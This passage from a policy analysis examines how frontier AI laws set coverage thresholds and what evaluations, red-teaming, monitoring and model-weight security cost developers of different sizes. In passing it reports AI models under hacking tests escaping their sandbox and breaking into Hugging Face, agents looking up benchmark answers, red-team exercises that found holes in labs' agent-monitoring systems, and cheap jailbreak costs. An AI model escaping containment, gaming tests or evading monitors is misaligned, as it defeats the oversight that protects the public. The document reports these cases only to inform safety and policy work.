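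The compute used to train one model is also a poor guide to its developer's budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the 2023 price of roughly $100 million each, that quarter's spending would buy about a hundred training runs of 10^26 operations, though much of it presumably went to experiments and serving customers.

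Compute tests can therefore miss rich companies, and they cover poorer ones as computing gets cheaper. California and New York limit the second problem with their revenue test. For a developer in the stricter tier, each $1 million of fixed compliance cost is less than 0.2 percent of revenue. The European threshold has no such limit. A run of 10^25 operations would have cost about $10 million at the 2023 price, so $1 million of fixed compliance cost would have added about 10 percent, and that percentage rises as computing gets cheaper.

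Some capabilities do not come from training compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that performs better when it has more computing time to answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

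Even the amount of computing used to train a model is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing that generates artificial training data, or the part of a failed training run that engineers have to repeat. They also imagine a developer using a covered model to find a more efficient design, then using that design to train a new model below the threshold. States could answer such questions differently, and a company near the threshold has an incentive to choose the answer that keeps it below.

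Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to show how misleading a narrow count can be. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, but this left out the cost of a stronger model that had helped to train it. Casper and colleagues recommend counting everything a developer spends on a project, except for free resources that others have published and work done only to reduce risks to society. Without the second exception, extra safety training could push a model over the threshold. California and New York count all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including any done for safety.

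Casper and colleagues also want separate compute and cost thresholds, either of which would trigger the duties. A developer can lower its compute by paying people to write training data, or lower its costs by generating the data with a model, but it is hard to do both. The final version of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Requiring both exempts more small labs, but it makes evasion easier because a developer only has to stay below one threshold.

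Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the main stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it in November 2026 as a basis for voluntary limits on AI progress. Unlike compute, it would reflect improvements from more efficient training methods. But Kaplan notes that it is unaffected by the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. It also does not show whether a developer can afford compliance.

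By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in the state's law. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check that it applies. The legislature would have to make any changes itself.

### The case for revenue

The venture capital firm a16z wants lawmakers to use revenue, instead of compute and training cost, to decide which AI developers a law covers. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make the firm's case in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. The firm manages funds that invest in startups, so it stands to gain if they are exempt from regulation.

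Their main argument is that a company with an expensive model may still be small. Investors give small AI teams large sums because training costs so much, even when the teams have few customers. Revenue comes later, once people pay for the company's product, and by then it can hire lawyers and pay for audits.

They also argue that nobody can assign training costs fairly when several companies build on each other's work. For example, DeepSeek used the output of its own reasoning model to train Meta's openly published Llama model, creating a new model. They put the cost of the final training run at under $1,000, but closer to $1 billion if a regulator also counted the research by both companies behind it. They estimate that up to 90 percent of a model's true cost comes before its final run.

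Revenue is a poor guide to danger, although the argument about ability to pay has merit. A lab with $2 billion from investors could train one of the world's most capable models, use it only internally, and have no revenue. Revenue is also an imperfect guide to ability to pay. That lab could afford a team of evaluators more easily than a company that earns $600 million and spends $900 million. Appenzeller and Perault concede that a low revenue threshold would cover startups whose costs still far exceed their income.

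Much depends on where the threshold is set. Appenzeller and Perault criticize a Colorado proposal whose $5 million threshold would cover many startups. They are more comfortable with a Texas proposal's $100 billion threshold, or with the $550 billion one that members of Congress used in a bill about market power. California's $500 million threshold is 100 times the Colorado figure but 1/200 of the Texas one. A $100 billion threshold would exempt companies for which the fixed cost of an evaluation team is trivial.

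Both states' laws apply only to developers of large models, and the stricter duties apply only to those that also have high revenue. For the stricter duties, this already gives startups most of the relief that Appenzeller and Perault ask for.

### The case for regulating companies

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies based on what they spend on AI research. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion, a figure they offer only as an illustration, on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The well-funded lab with $20 million in revenue would be covered if it spent more than half of its $2 billion on this work in a year, whereas a revenue test would exempt it.

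They compare AI with banking, where the product changes quickly and its safety depends on how the company behaves every day. A developer can fail to vet its staff, lose a valuable training method to a foreign government, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. None of these failures is a property of a particular model. Two models can also be riskier together than apart if one is a capable agent and the other has dangerous knowledge of biology.

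A company-based rule could also reduce compliance work. A law that requires a report for every "new" model has to define when a modified model counts as new, and a developer that updates its models often may have to argue over that definition with each update. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports on the company's activities, plus a report before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. Regular reports cost much the same however many models a company releases, so a small lab with frequent releases would benefit most. The fixed cost would also be light for any company above the threshold, because each $1 million would be at most 0.1 percent of its yearly research spending.

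One objection is that a company could split its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. Their reply is stronger against restructuring than against creative accounting, because somebody has to decide which salaries and computers count as AI research. A company spending $1.1 billion could book some of them under product development, and it would have the same incentive to get below the threshold as a bank just above a size threshold.

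The harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far below the threshold. If a lab spending $50 million a year can build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, a $1 billion threshold misses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They think the frontier would still need its own rules, and that society should invest heavily in defences such as better protection for critical infrastructure. California's legislature knowingly left the same gap, writing in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary.

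### Customers, government testing and the federal bills

A small lab can face safety requirements that no statute imposes on it. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, written for a law firm before New York amended the Act, Peltz and Lawrence (2025) expected the Act to affect companies outside its scope when customers vet their suppliers. A hospital or bank that has seen a large developer's risk assessment may ask a small lab for something similar. The lab can refuse and lose the sale, so its compliance cost depends on which customers it wants. Public agencies can also set such conditions in their contracts. A federal contract can instead reduce a developer's duties, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the contract's terms.

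Government testing before release has so far applied to the leading companies. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, after the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. A small lab well behind the frontier has little reason to expect such a request, but a delay would hurt it more than it would hurt a large company if the lab had only one product to sell.

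Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of them would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to comply with both federal and state rules.

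Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Under it, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it puts the company's business interests first.

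The technology investor David Sacks objects that the draft would cover too many companies. It treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A well-funded startup could already afford a training run of that size in 2023, which supports his prediction. But by Kaplan's figures, a threshold of 10^26 would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, which is a reason a drafter might choose the lower one. Pairing 10^25 with a revenue test, as California and New York do with 10^26, would keep more of the leading companies' models under the law while sparing startups the heavier duties.

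## What evaluations and red-teaming cost

How much a small lab gains from staying below these thresholds depends on what the duties cost. Some evaluation costs are public because independent researchers have published what they spent on testing AI models. Most of their figures are for agent benchmarks, sets of tasks that a model must complete with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

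### The price of agent benchmarks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The models' 21,730 attempts at tasks cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each.

Some benchmarks cost far more than that average suggests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI testing researchers, lists prices for individual tests. One run of GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and reasoning, cost up to $2,829. PaperBench, in which a model has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500, including around $8,000 for the model's attempts and $1,320 for a second model to grade them.

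These prices cover a single run, but an agent's results vary from run to run. On one customer service benchmark, the success rate fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Running everything eight times would raise the cost of the nine-benchmark study from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench to more than $75,000.

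Divided among nine models, $320,000 comes to about $36,000 per model. The table compares this with three training budgets.

| Training budget | Nine benchmarks, run once ($4,400) | Nine benchmarks, run eight times ($36,000) | The same plus PaperBench, run eight times ($112,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.44% | 3.6% | 11% |
| $10 million | 0.044% | 0.36% | 1.1% |
| $100 million | 0.004% | 0.036% | 0.11% |

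The percentages fall tenfold from row to row because the table treats the cost as entirely fixed. At 2023 prices, the computing needed to reach the European threshold cost roughly $10 million, and the computing needed to reach the American one cost roughly $100 million. A lab with a $1 million training budget was well below both, so the first row shows what it would pay if lawmakers or customers extended the duties to it.

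The table probably exaggerates the small lab's disadvantage, since a cheaper model usually costs less to test. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $75 per million of output, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives costs for seven of the nine benchmarks. Testing one agent on all seven cost about $800 at the median. The cheapest runs on each benchmark add up to about $20, and the most expensive to about $7,600.

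Suppose a model that cost $1 million to train costs a tenth as much to run as one that cost $10 million. If testing the larger model costs $36,000, the same tests on the smaller model cost $3,600, and both developers spend 0.36 percent of their training budget. Actual running costs are not so neatly proportional to training costs. A small lab that fine-tunes a large, openly published model spends little on training but has to test a model that is expensive to run.

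The cost also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and controls when it retries. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40 percent of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42 percent. A team that knows which scaffold to use can save a lot of money, and large developers have more people with that experience.

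### Why agent tests are hard to shrink

Researchers have found ways to make older, static tests much cheaper. In these tests, the model answers each question once, without using tools. The article on Hugging Face describes how one team cut a test of 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 percent. Another team found that a large suite of static tests could rank models in nearly the same order with a hundredth to a two-hundredth of the computing. This works because many questions are redundant, and the differences between models show up in a small subset.

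Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut, usually dozens or hundreds instead of thousands, and each task takes many steps. The results also depend on the scaffold, so a subset of tasks that ranks agents correctly with one scaffold may not do so with another.

Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents solved. If a fraction p of agents solve a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half succeed but about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. The filter removes 44 to 70 percent of the tasks, making a benchmark 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. The Hugging Face article rounds this to between 2 and 3.5 times.

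Even this saving may not apply to safety tests. The smaller benchmarks preserved the ranking of agents well, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, but predicted their actual scores much less reliably. A ranking is enough to choose between two coding assistants, but a developer judging whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon needs to know how capable the model is. The filter also removes the tasks that almost no earlier model could solve, and success on one of those may be the first sign of a dangerous new ability.

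Another way to save money is to repeat each question fewer times. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a free program from the UK's AI Security Institute that checks during a test how precise the results are. By default, it calculates a range that contains the model's true success rate with 97 percent probability. In nine trials of about 2,000 planned runs each, the program stopped once that range was narrower than five percentage points or further runs barely narrowed it. This removed between 57 and 97 percent of the runs. Stopping early shifted the model's overall score by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 points at most.

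All nine trials used static tests, and every success rate was at least 1 percent. Below that rate, the program treats the range as five times wider than it is, because even one success at a dangerous task can matter. The savings on tests for rare, dangerous abilities are therefore probably smaller.

Meanwhile, tests are getting longer. The AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations of leading models now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and that tests with a fixed budget can underestimate what the newest agents can do. At Claude Opus 4.1's prices, a 200-million-token test would cost between $3,000 and $15,000, depending on how many tokens are output. A developer can therefore make its model look less capable by spending less on the test. The laws in California and New York largely leave the amount of testing to the developer's own framework.

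### Test material and studies with people

The nine benchmarks measure useful abilities such as writing software and booking flights. They do not cover cybersecurity or biological weapons, so $36,000 per model is a lower bound on the cost of safety testing.

Safety tests can require expensive material. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a customer asked EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, many times the price of running the nine benchmarks. One AI company replied that its model could look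 for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would be cheaper but could put real systems at risk.

Developers also need to know whether a model helps people who lack expertise. In a typical study, one group of novices attempts a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help, while another group has only ordinary sources such as a search engine. There is no standard public price for such a study, but a rough calculation shows what drives it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

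n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. If the model raises the rate from 10 to 20 percent, n is 196, so the study needs 392 people. At an assumed $30 an hour for 20 hours, their pay comes to about $235,000, before the cost of supervisors, laboratory space and ethical review. Detecting a smaller rise, from 10 to 15 percent, takes about 1,360 people and $820,000.

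The formula does not depend on the developer's size. A small lab's model may cost little to run, but the participants want the same pay. This kind of human work is therefore much closer to a fixed cost than computing is.

### Red-teamers and outside evaluators

The cost of red-teaming depends partly on how well the model resists attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks FAR.AI tried. Finding a fault in a weakly protected model can thus be very cheap. When a model is well protected, the red team has no obvious point at which to stop, so the developer has to decide how much testing without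 finding a fault is enough.

Developers rarely publish what they pay expert red-teamers, but the staff time spent on some exercises is public. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had one employee spend three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, also spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. At an assumed $400,000 a year per specialist, including overheads, the staff time cost about $23,000 at Anthropic and $46,000 at OpenAI. These figures leave out the developers' own staff, who had to arrange access, answer questions and fix the faults.

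Investigating an incident can cost far more. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. The access presumably cost OpenAI less than that, since a model's list price includes a margin.

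METR's budget gives some idea of how much money an evaluator needs between incidents. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that its three main areas of work (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) could each use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, METR had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. This money pays for research and for work on several companies' models, so it can't be converted into a price per evaluation.

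Outside testing is also shifting from one-off checks to continuous work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

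Leading companies promised such access in September 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the promised access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources.

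Embedded evaluators cost a developer money all year, whereas a final test costs nothing in a year without a release. Even a small company would need at least one evaluator. Two would equal nearly 7 percent of the staff at a lab with 30 employees, but less than 0.1 percent at a company with 3,000. A large company needs more evaluators because it runs more projects, but probably not a hundred times as many.

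### What drives each cost

The costs differ in what makes them grow.

| Item | Driver | Public price or staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up tests | Per developer | Up to a person-week per benchmark without shared software |
| Running agent benchmarks | Per model released | About $4,400 for nine benchmarks, or $36,000 with eight runs of each |
| Special test material | Per risk area | $50,000–100,000 for one unpublished software flaw |
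| Studies with novices | Per risk area, and again for a much more capable model | No standard price |
| Expert red-teaming of a model | Per model and risk area | No standard price |
| Red-teaming of internal monitoring | Per developer | Three to six person-weeks per exercise |
| Embedded evaluators | Per developer, all year | No standard price |
| Monitoring and filters | Per query or unit of computing | About 20% of the computing they cover, at OpenAI |

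Costs per developer and per risk area give large firms the greatest advantage. A small lab whose model might help with biology, chemistry and hacking has to examine three risk areas, just as a leading company does. It can save money if its model is plainly too weak to be dangerous in one of them, since a cheap preliminary test may show this.

When each model is evaluated separately, total costs rise with the number of releases. A developer that updates its product every month cannot repeat a large study with novices each time.

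The table gives full prices, which overstate the compliance cost of a developer that would run the tests anyway.

### Safeguards that run with every use

Monitoring and filters are different because a developer pays for them whenever someone uses the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach to watch its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

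At that rate, a lab with $1 million of covered computing pays $200,000, and a company with $1 billion pays $200 million. Both pay an extra 20 percent of their covered computing bill, so the scale elasticity is 1 and size brings no advantage. Once a developer has more than $180,000 of covered computing, monitoring costs more than the $36,000 for eight runs of the nine benchmarks.

The percentage might still be higher for a small lab if its model is small. Suppose the monitor is a model that needs one unit of computing to check each response. If the main model needs five units to write the response, the monitor adds 20 percent. If a smaller model needs only one unit, the same monitor adds 100 percent. A small lab could use a weaker monitor to lower the percentage, at the risk of missing more.

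Building the monitor, testing it and fixing the flaws that red-teamers find adds a fixed cost. OpenAI also stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened and red-teamed its research systems, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. A company loses lead time during such a pause, and the 20 percent does not include that loss. A company that can run smaller training jobs in the meantime, as OpenAI did, can bear a pause more easily than a lab with only one model in development.

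### Sharing the cost

Free software removes some of the setup work. Kapoor and colleagues report that preparing a single benchmark could take a person-week, and that their shared testing software cut this to hours. The software can also spread tests over hundreds of rented computers, which reduces the running time from weeks to hours. At the assumed salary of $400,000, nine person-weeks would cost about $69,000. A lab starting from nothing may therefore save more by using the software than the $36,000 it would spend on the tests themselves.

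The AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, is free too, and other groups build on it. Pilditch's stopping program works with it. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of scientific tasks for AI agents, adds a toolkit to it that reports the cost of each test. The toolkit uses a fixed list of model prices so that later price changes don't distort comparisons.

Sharing results could save more. According to the article on Hugging Face, an AI company, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run nearly the same test on the same model. The EvalEval Coalition has created a common format, Every Eval Ever, for publishing detailed results that others can reuse. If every result served two groups, the cost per group would halve. But the first test of a new model, which the developer needs before release, would cost as much as before. Labs that fine-tune an openly published model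 gain most, since they can compare their version with existing results for the original.

Sharing a test's questions can spoil it. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. A Cisco scientist told Axios that when every model scores 95 percent, companies may be training on the test. Some safety tests therefore have to stay secret, so a small lab can use them only if their owner agrees to run them.

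Tests also go out of date. The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) describes leading models outpacing hacking benchmarks, so frontier developers have to keep paying for new ones. A lab a year or two behind can still learn something from the tests the leaders have outgrown, and can run them more cheaply. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Even at the slowest rate, a test that costs $36,000 today would cost $4,000 next year on a model that performs equally well, although the pay of novices and red-teamers would not fall with it.

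Governments and donors pay for some testing. Taxpayers fund the staff of the AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government and presents its independent evaluations as a complement to the developers' own. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses a large amount of free access to their models. The *Support us* page of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes benchmark results, lists a grant of $22.7 million for general support in October 2026 and one of $600,000 for computing in July.

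Little of this free testing reaches small labs. METR's updates page for 2026 lists eight reviews and evaluations of particular companies' models or systems, all concerning Anthropic or OpenAI. FAR.AI's public tracker began with four leading models. This focus makes sense if the aim is to find the greatest dangers, but it gives the richest developers most of the subsidy.

Evaluators have little spare capacity, either. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes METR as saying that it was struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments asked for. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection with other testers, and a usage cap prevents them from running large tests. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding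 their work with outside evaluators, which will add to the demands on the same few organisations.

A small lab that wants an outside evaluation may therefore have to buy one. In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill that requires the state to certify independent testing organisations by January 2028. Certification could enlarge the market and make it easier for small labs to hire a tester, but it could also keep prices high if few organisations qualify.

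## What protecting model weights costs

Testing costs depend largely on the model and how often the developer releases a new one, but the cost of protecting model weights depends mostly on who might steal them. A criminal gang has the same tools whether it attacks a lab with 30 employees or a company with 3,000, so both need defences that can stop the gang.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and staging armed break-ins. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Strong protection against one method does not make up for weak protection against another, so a lab with a tenth of a larger lab's budget can't protect its weights by blocking only a tenth of the methods.

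The defender's size has some effect on the cost, because a bigger company has more employees who could be bribed and more offices, computers and software to protect. Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading AI labs have up to billions of lines of code.

### Five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attacker that each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

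| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Multifactor login, access logs, a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, qualified staff always available |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, several people's approval for sensitive access, elite outside experts who try to break in, two independent layers of defence |
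| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, chips that protect the weights during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, tight limits on hardware and software suppliers, eight layers |

According to RAND, cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, which consist mostly of good practice for any technology company. They disagreed about SL4 and SL5, especially about measures that would slow down research. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. This measure is easier for a small lab, because it would exclude nobody at a lab with 20 employees but almost everybody at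 a large company.

In their own policies, developers set the level of security according to what a model can do. AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety plans, reports that Google DeepMind recommends security between SL2 and SL4, depending on the model's capabilities. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also requires stricter security once a model reaches certain capabilities. Under such a policy, a small lab would need the same level of security as a large one with an equally capable model. The European Code of Practice calls for protection close to SL3, whatever a developer's revenue.

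### What SL5 requires years in advance

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what a developer would need for the highest security level. It was written for a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, developers could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

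Six months is too short for much of the work. Chip makers have to design security features into a chip before it is manufactured, so a developer must negotiate with them years ahead. The buildings have to follow US intelligence agencies' rules for secret facilities, with interlocking doors at every entrance, almost no windows, and shielding to keep electronic signals from leaking out. Computers that hold the weights also need shielded racks that weaken those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The developer has to vet its staff for five levels of access and repeat the checks every 13 months for those with the most access.

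At least two authorised people must be present in the secure area at all times. If the area operates day and night, this takes about ten full-time employees, each working 1,800 hours a year. That is a third of the staff at a lab with 30 employees and about 0.3 percent at a company with 3,000.

These costs rise in steps. A second model in the same building adds little, but a company with several sites pays again for each site. A small lab has little influence over chip makers, although it can probably buy secure chips once a larger customer has persuaded a manufacturer to make them.

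Even a rich developer may not be able to protect its model weights through spending alone. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks can keep out agents of a determined state, and think developers may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. In *Security*, a talk given the year before, Thiergart (2025) called US government clearances too slow for AI companies and noted that many of their technical staff are not US citizens.

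In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers can now build SL5 data centres for running finished models, but these would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which excludes most of what a small lab sells.

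### The few published figures

No one appears to have published what it would cost to bring a developer up to any of the five levels. The closest figure is a staffing estimate in Anthropic's 2025 policy. The company expected its stricter security standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or related tasks. The standard covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not by state hackers who specifically target the company. Anthropic replaced this version of the policy in February 2026.

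If every lab needed the same percentage of its staff for security, the cost would be proportional to size, but the estimate of 5 to 10 percent comes from one large company. At a lab with 30 employees, that would be 1.5 to 3 people. RAND expects qualified security staff to be available constantly even at SL2. If that means one person on shift at all hours, the lab needs about five people, or 17 percent of its staff. It could manage with fewer if they took turns being on call or if it hired an outside monitoring service.

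Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". This is the cost of a national programme with government-owned buildings, and can't be converted into a cost for one developer.

The main drawback of protecting model weights may be slower research. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, argues that this matters more than what a company spends on security staff and equipment. If fewer employees can use the weights or discuss how a model works, fewer can help improve it. Brundage says a slowdown of, for example, 50 percent would be untenable for a company with close competitors, but adds that most security measures have a much smaller effect. He gives no measurements, and neither does Thiergart, who expects "prohibitive productivity costs" if AI companies divide up information as strictly as secret government programmes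 do.

Slowing down research is closer to a proportional cost than a fixed one. If security measures waste 2 percent of researchers' time, a developer of any size loses 2 percent of its research spending. The percentage could be higher at a small lab, where the same person may train the model, fix the servers and talk to customers, and so need access to everything.

### Renting security along with computers

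A lab that rents its computers shares the cost of guarding them with the provider's other customers, much as a small bank shares the cost of core software by buying it from a supplier. The provider has large fixed costs for fences, guards and access systems but charges by use, so the lab pays roughly in proportion to the computing it needs. At SL1, RAND advises developers to use standard security products because those who build their own are more likely to add weaknesses than remove them.

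A lab that rents computers still has to protect its passwords, laptops and cloud settings, because a thief who logs in as an employee can avoid the data center's guards. Thiergart said in 2025 that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops. Renting also does not necessarily transfer responsibility for security. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to document how its models would meet the same standard on a partner's computers.

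A lab also cannot assume that a provider's security certificate covers everything. During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, to recover from faults. A complete checkpoint is as useful to a thief as the finished weights, but FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards do not do enough to protect checkpoints.

Renting helps less at the highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, because few providers are likely to offer what they require. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that adding security features to a finished data centre costs more than building them in, and is sometimes impossible. A small lab therefore depends on the features that bigger customers requested when the provider designed the data centre.

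Shared facilities and software could reduce this disadvantage. Nevo proposes small government-funded sites that could take in a model if its developer discovers only after training that the model needs the strongest protection. A small lab would benefit most, since it could not build such a site itself. Brundage suggests that governments and donors pay for free, well-documented software that lets employees use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy its weights.

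### Publishing the weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies. Weight security then costs almost nothing for developers of any size. Before release, a developer still has to protect the weights if it wants to be able to cancel the release, for example because a final test reveals a dangerous ability. It may also want to keep its training methods secret, and these are harder to guard than weights because an employee can remember them.

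The saving gives a small lab a reason to publish its weights even if doing so is unwise. Publishing lets outsiders study and adapt a model, but it also gives attackers weights they would otherwise have had to steal. A rule that requires SL3 for secret weights and nothing for published ones could therefore make a dangerous model easier to obtain. RAND wants developers to base the decision to publish on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it.

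This incentive has limits. Competitors can run a published model without paying its developer, so the lab may lose more in sales than it saves on security. Publishing the weights may also make other safety duties harder to meet. Anthropic warns in its 2025 policy that a model with published weights might be unable to pass red-teaming tests, because users can remove its safeguards with further training.

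### Whether small labs face weaker attackers

A thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than one anyone can download. A small lab whose models trail the best published ones may therefore need only SL1 or SL2, mostly to protect its customers' data and its own code. Weight security would then cost it far less than meeting the requirements for SL3 and above.

This advantage shrinks as the lab's models approach the frontier. RAND counts one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta and the French startup Mistral. Being a minor target is also weak protection against states. An unknown flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can use it against another target for much less.

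Smaller models are also easier to steal. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, and one with 10 billion takes up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. If a data centre's outgoing connection is limited to one megabyte per second, the large model takes 23 days to copy and the small one less than six hours. The same limit may therefore give a big developer weeks to notice a theft but a small developer only a few hours.

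### A hypothetical security budget

Suppose two developers have equally capable models and both aim for SL3. One is a small lab with 50 employees that spends $50 million a year, including $30 million on computing. The other is a large company with 2,500 employees that spends $5 billion a year.

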